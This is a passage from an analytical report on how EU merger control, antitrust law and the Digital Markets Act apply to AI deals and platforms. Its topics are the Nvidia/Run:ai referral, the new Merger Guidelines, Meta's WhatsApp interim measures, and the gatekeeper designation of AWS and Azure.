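A growing number of member states, including Italy, Denmark and Ireland, have call-in powers, which let a national authority demand review of a merger below its usual thresholds. The Court of Justice requires a country that refers a deal to the Commission to be competent to review it, and a country with a call-in power can argue that it was. Weil's *Catch me if you can*, a law firm commentary, describes how the Commission quickly began to encourage referrals from these countries after the Illumina judgment.

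The Commission soon used this route for Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers divide work among AI chips. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, according to a Commission statement republished by EU Reporter. The Italian authority called in the deal because it saw concrete risks to competition, then asked the Commission to review it. The Commission accepted the request on 31 October 2024 and cleared the purchase in December.

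Nvidia sued in January 2025 even though it had won approval. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025) summarizes two arguments. Nvidia mainly argues that the referral breached the Illumina judgment and the principle of legal certainty because it was based on a loosely defined, discretionary power that Italy used after the fact. It also argues that Italy requested the referral too late.

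The case, T-15/25, is before the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, and either side can appeal its ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. At a hearing, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). This matters to the main argument because, if Italy lawfully called in the deal under its own law, it had the power to review it, and the wording of the Illumina judgment seems to allow the referral. The General Court had not yet ruled in early December 2026.

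Nvidia's concern about certainty is reasonable, because a company can calculate its turnover before it signs a contract but cannot reliably predict whether an authority will see a risk to competition. The uncertainty grows if several countries have call-in powers with different conditions and deadlines. But Run:ai had almost no revenue, so lower turnover thresholds would probably not have caught the deal unless legislators had set them so low that they also caught thousands of harmless deals. A threshold based on price, like Germany's, is more predictable, but it can still miss a deal if the target has few users in the country.

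If Nvidia wins on its main argument, member states with call-in powers could still review such deals under national law, but the Commission would lose its main way of taking over those reviews. A buyer might then face several national reviews of one deal, or a review by a small authority with little experience of AI. If Nvidia wins only on the deadline, the effect would be much narrower, since authorities could avoid the problem by acting sooner.

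The DMA requires gatekeepers such as Microsoft to inform the Commission of planned acquisitions in the digital sector, whatever the companies' turnover. The Commission passes this information to the member states, which can call in a deal or refer it. The duty to inform does not itself give the Commission power to block a deal, and it covers a mass hiring only if the hiring amounts to a concentration.

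### Antitrust review after the fact

Authorities can also examine some acquisitions after completion, under Article 102's ban on abuse of dominance. The Court of Justice confirmed in March 2023 that national authorities can do this when a merger fell below all the thresholds and no authority had reviewed it in advance. The French broadcasting company Towercast had brought the case after complaining about a competitor's purchase of another rival.

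The conditions are strict. The buyer must already be dominant, and the authority must show that the purchase substantially impedes competition, not just that it made the buyer somewhat stronger. The court referred to a market where the only companies left are those whose behaviour depends on the dominant one. Within a week of the judgment, Belgium's authority opened an investigation into the telecoms company Proximus over its purchase of a smaller rival, EDPnet. Proximus later sold EDPnet, so the threat of a case can matter even without a final decision.

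This route would probably have been hard to use against Microsoft's deal with Inflection. An authority would have had to show that Microsoft was dominant in a market the deal affected, such as chatbots, where OpenAI's ChatGPT was far ahead. Nvidia's strong position in AI chips makes it a more plausible target, but an authority would still have to explain how buying a software company or a model-sharing platform impeded competition. In addition, once a buyer has absorbed a start-up's engineers and stopped its projects, an authority reviewing the deal afterwards cannot easily recreate the competitor.

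### The new Merger Guidelines

The Commission has also revised how it assesses the mergers that reach it. It announced new Merger Guidelines on 7 December 2026, which will apply to mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and include the Commission's first detailed guidance on killer acquisitions, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The Commission had already expressed concern about such deals in its April draft, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines, launches public consultation* (2026).

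The guidelines also introduce an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that involve research projects or innovative start-ups and that the Commission considers unproblematic. The shield is meant to reassure investors, who often hope to recover their money by selling a start-up to a larger company. In certain circumstances, the draft version protected the purchase of a "small innovative company" from intervention on any theory of harm. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”* argues that the shield would mostly help smaller companies grow, while the buyers most associated with killer acquisitions would face a separate test of whether the deal entrenched their position.

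An earlier draft seen by Reuters excluded gatekeepers and the largest company in the relevant market from the shield, according to Infinity Compliance's *EU may let startups claim innovation benefits in M&A*. Under that version, a developer such as Mistral AI might have used the shield to buy a smaller start-up, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google could not have. The exclusion makes sense because a start-up's sale to a gatekeeper is more likely to remove a future challenger. But it would also make those companies less attractive as buyers, and they may be the only ones willing to pay a high price for some start-ups.

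The guidelines do not change which deals the Commission can review, because only the EU's legislators can amend the regulation. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* describes the draft as guidance on deals with an EU dimension and notes that the legal test is unchanged.

This also limits how the guidelines can apply to minority stakes. Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU* lists stakes without control among the areas where the draft would extend scrutiny. The Commission can consider such a stake when it reviews another merger, for example if the buyer already owns part of the target's main competitor. It cannot use the guidelines to review the purchase of the stake itself.

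The new guidance on killer acquisitions has a similar weakness, because a company still developing its first product often has little turnover, so its sale is unlikely to reach the Commission without a referral. The General Court's ruling on whether to uphold the Run:ai referral will therefore partly determine how often the Commission can apply the guidance to AI start-ups.

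## What has the Commission done about exclusivity, distribution and cloud since?

Since 2024 the Commission has used the antitrust rules and the DMA mainly against obstacles that AI developers face, such as blocked access to customers and dependence on a few cloud companies. It came closest to addressing the partnerships themselves when it questioned Microsoft about its contract with OpenAI.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and exclusivity

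In March 2024 the Commission sent requests for information to several large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. After reading the replies, it sent further questions about the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. In the June 2024 speech republished by IEU Monitoring, Vestager said the Commission wanted to know whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors. She also said that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, which left the antitrust rules as the main way to examine the contract.

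The exclusivity dated from July 2019, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced what they called an exclusive computing partnership. It could prevent other cloud companies from selling computing power to OpenAI and from attracting customers by selling OpenAI's models.

Microsoft and OpenAI later loosened these terms. In January 2025 Microsoft said that OpenAI could buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft first declined to supply it. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft had given up this right of first refusal and that OpenAI had committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Azure kept exclusive rights to sell API access to OpenAI's models. In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was no longer exclusive.

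The companies did not attribute any of these changes to a competition authority. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, but they focused on its charitable mission, not on competition between clouds. OpenAI also had a strong commercial motive for the changes, because it wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build for it. The Commission's questions may have added some pressure, but the timing alone is poor evidence that they did.

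A request for information does not open a formal case, and the Commission does not have to announce that it has dropped an inquiry at this stage. Kowalski and colleagues mentioned the requests in September 2024 without reporting a result. The Commission can still punish past conduct, but a case about the old clauses would achieve less now because other cloud providers can already compete for OpenAI's business, except for the very large share that OpenAI has promised to Azure.

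### Gemini Nano on Samsung phones

Vestager also announced that the Commission was asking about Google's arrangement with Samsung to pre-install Gemini Nano, a small Google model, on certain Samsung devices. She worried that large companies, "alone or in alliances with preferred partners", could make it hard for smaller developers to reach users.

Small models matter here because they can run on a phone without an internet connection. The industry had long assumed that a model's performance depended on its size and the amount of training data, which favoured developers with a lot of money. Kowalski and colleagues thought the race to build efficient small models might break that pattern. If a cheap model is good enough for a phone, more companies can afford to make one. But they still have to get it onto the phone, and a user who already has a working model has little reason to look for another.

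How much the Samsung deal restricts competition depends on its terms. Rivals lose little if Samsung can install a second model and users can easily switch, but they lose access to all buyers of those phones if Google pays Samsung to install no other model. Vestager did not say whether the deal was exclusive, and the staff brief described the questions about pre-installation as an attempt to find out whether such deals might raise concerns. Samsung is a large phone maker, not a small developer in need of capital, so this inquiry was about distribution rather than investment.

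### Meta and WhatsApp

The Commission went much further when Meta closed WhatsApp to rival AI assistants. Businesses can connect their software to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API, so that customers can message them there. AI companies used the same interface. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said that until January 2026 WhatsApp users could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, as well as to Meta's own assistant, Meta AI.

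Meta introduced a policy on 15 October 2025 that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the WhatsApp interface. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December and sent Meta a statement of objections, its formal list of charges, in February 2026. On 4 March Meta let the assistants back in for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent in practice to the ban, according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026). In April it told Meta it intended to order it to restore access.

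On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp until the investigation ends (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had five working days to return to the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. It risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

This was only the second interim measures decision under the EU's current antitrust procedure, after one against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. To impose such measures, the Commission must show that, "at first sight", a company has broken the law, which is easier than proving a full case, and that waiting for a final decision risks serious and irreparable harm to competition.

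The Commission found that Meta had probably been dominant in consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It described the ban as a refusal to provide access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for other companies and had previously opened to them. This description affects which legal test applies. A dominant company normally has to share an asset with its rivals only if they cannot compete without it. But in a February 2025 judgment on Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice held that this condition does not apply to a platform that its owner developed for others to use.

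The distinction weakens what might otherwise be Meta's best argument, that AI assistants do not need WhatsApp. People can open ChatGPT in a browser or install its app, and hundreds of millions have done so. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission's full decision, published in October 2026, rejected this argument, along with Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

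The Commission bases its case for urgency on network effects and on how people adopt new products. The market for AI assistants is still young enough for a small company to challenge a large one. If millions of people get used to Meta AI because it is the only assistant in an app they open every day, rivals lose the users and revenue they need to improve. An investigation can take years, and a decision in a start-up's favour would do little for it if it had already closed.

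This prediction is more convincing for Luzia or Poke than for ChatGPT, which became the leading chatbot without depending on WhatsApp. The case for acting early is that if the Commission is wrong, Meta will have carried its rivals' messages for free for a few years, at some expense, whereas wrongly refusing to act might have put some of those rivals out of business.

Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some force, because the order covers every general-purpose assistant, whatever the size of its owner, although the Commission had stressed the danger to small challengers.

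The order restores Meta's own earlier terms, which gave these assistants free access until October 2025. A lower fee might have answered both sides' concerns, but the Commission would have had to work out a fair price during an urgent procedure. Ribera said the fee Meta had offered was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but gave no details. The order can last until June 2029. The main investigation continues and will decide whether Meta abused a dominant position under Article 102, as Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains.

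The Meta case applies the staff brief's concern about distribution to WhatsApp. Meta was promoting its own assistant rather than a partner's, so the case does not concern investment. But it could still affect investment, because a start-up that can reach customers through WhatsApp has less reason to accept a large company's money in return for distribution.

### How the DMA reaches AI

WhatsApp is also a designated service under the DMA, yet the Commission relied on Article 102. The DMA requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival messaging apps that request it, but legislators did not design that duty for AI assistants seeking access to the business interface.

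Some AI products might fit one of the act's listed categories themselves. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, and one that carries out tasks through other services might count as a virtual assistant. The company behind such a service normally becomes a gatekeeper if it is large enough and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of these numbers, but it must first investigate and show that the service is an important gateway with an entrenched position.

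The Commission has already designated Google's search engine under the DMA, so an AI feature that Google adds to it needs no new designation. The DMA's duties for search, including the ban on favouring Google's own services in rankings, still apply. A start-up offering a similar feature on its own website has no such duties.

The DMA leaves large gaps in its coverage of the AI supply chain. It does not list chips or foundation models, so a company that sells only those falls outside it. But it has listed cloud computing from the start, and cloud is where most of the investors in AI developers make their money.

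### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Azure, the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In a third investigation, it is assessing whether the DMA's existing duties are suitable for cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority joined the Commission's team for all three.

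The Commission told Amazon and Microsoft on 25 June 2026 that it was inclined to designate them. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) acknowledges that neither service met the numerical thresholds. It relies instead on the companies' turnover, investments and large customer bases, and on the cost of switching to another provider. It also says that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that the two services seemed to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates.

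The Commission used Amazon's and Microsoft's partnerships with AI developers as evidence of the two companies' strength, but did not decide whether any of the partnerships was harmful. A partnership can strengthen the investor's cloud business even if the developer stays independent. For example, if a bank wants to use a developer's models and they are available on only one cloud, it may move its other computing there too.

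Critics disputed whether a cloud service is a gateway in the sense the DMA requires. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues in *Clouded Judgment* that the Commission confused gatekeeping with size. Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, traces the difficulty to the DMA itself, which legislators designed around platforms with two groups of users. An app store, for example, stands between app developers and phone owners and can decide which apps the owners see, but a cloud company sells computing to a bank, whose customers may never learn which cloud it uses.

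That is a serious objection to the word "gateway", but a weaker one to the Commission's concern. A bank that cannot afford to leave AWS depends on Amazon whether or not Amazon can steer the bank's customers. The courts will have to decide whether such dependence is enough under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Manganelli accepts that cloud markets have a problem but doubts that the DMA's tests can capture it.

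The Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on 8 December 2026. It had prepared a draft decision by early October and planned to adopt it in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the companies have six months to comply, which gives them until June 2027. AWS called the decision "wrong on the facts and the law" and said it would appeal. Microsoft objected that the Commission was "ignoring the growing power" of Google, the third-largest cloud company.

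Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but some supporters of designation agree. Open Markets Institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* welcomes the Commission's move but warns that leaving Google out could give it an unfair advantage. The group says Google's cloud is smaller but reinforces its power in AI, search and advertising. The result is especially odd for Anthropic, because Amazon and Google both invest in it and supply it with cloud services, but only Amazon's cloud now has gatekeeper duties.

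Those duties should make it easier for customers to combine or change cloud services. They overlap with the EU's Data Act, which already gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* warns that the two laws differ on enforcement, timelines and data transfer, so Amazon and Microsoft may have to follow two sets of rules for the same service.

Easier switching removes only some of an AI developer's ties to an investor. If Alder, the invented cloud company that invested in Birch, were a gatekeeper, Birch might be able to move its data and software at lower cost. But it would still have €700 million of credits that it could spend only with Alder. It would probably also still be bound by its promise to use no other cloud, because the DMA's rule against disproportionate termination terms covers a gatekeeper's general conditions, and the two companies negotiated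 this promise individually. To challenge that promise, the Commission would most likely have to use Articles 101 and 102, under which it questioned Microsoft in 2024.
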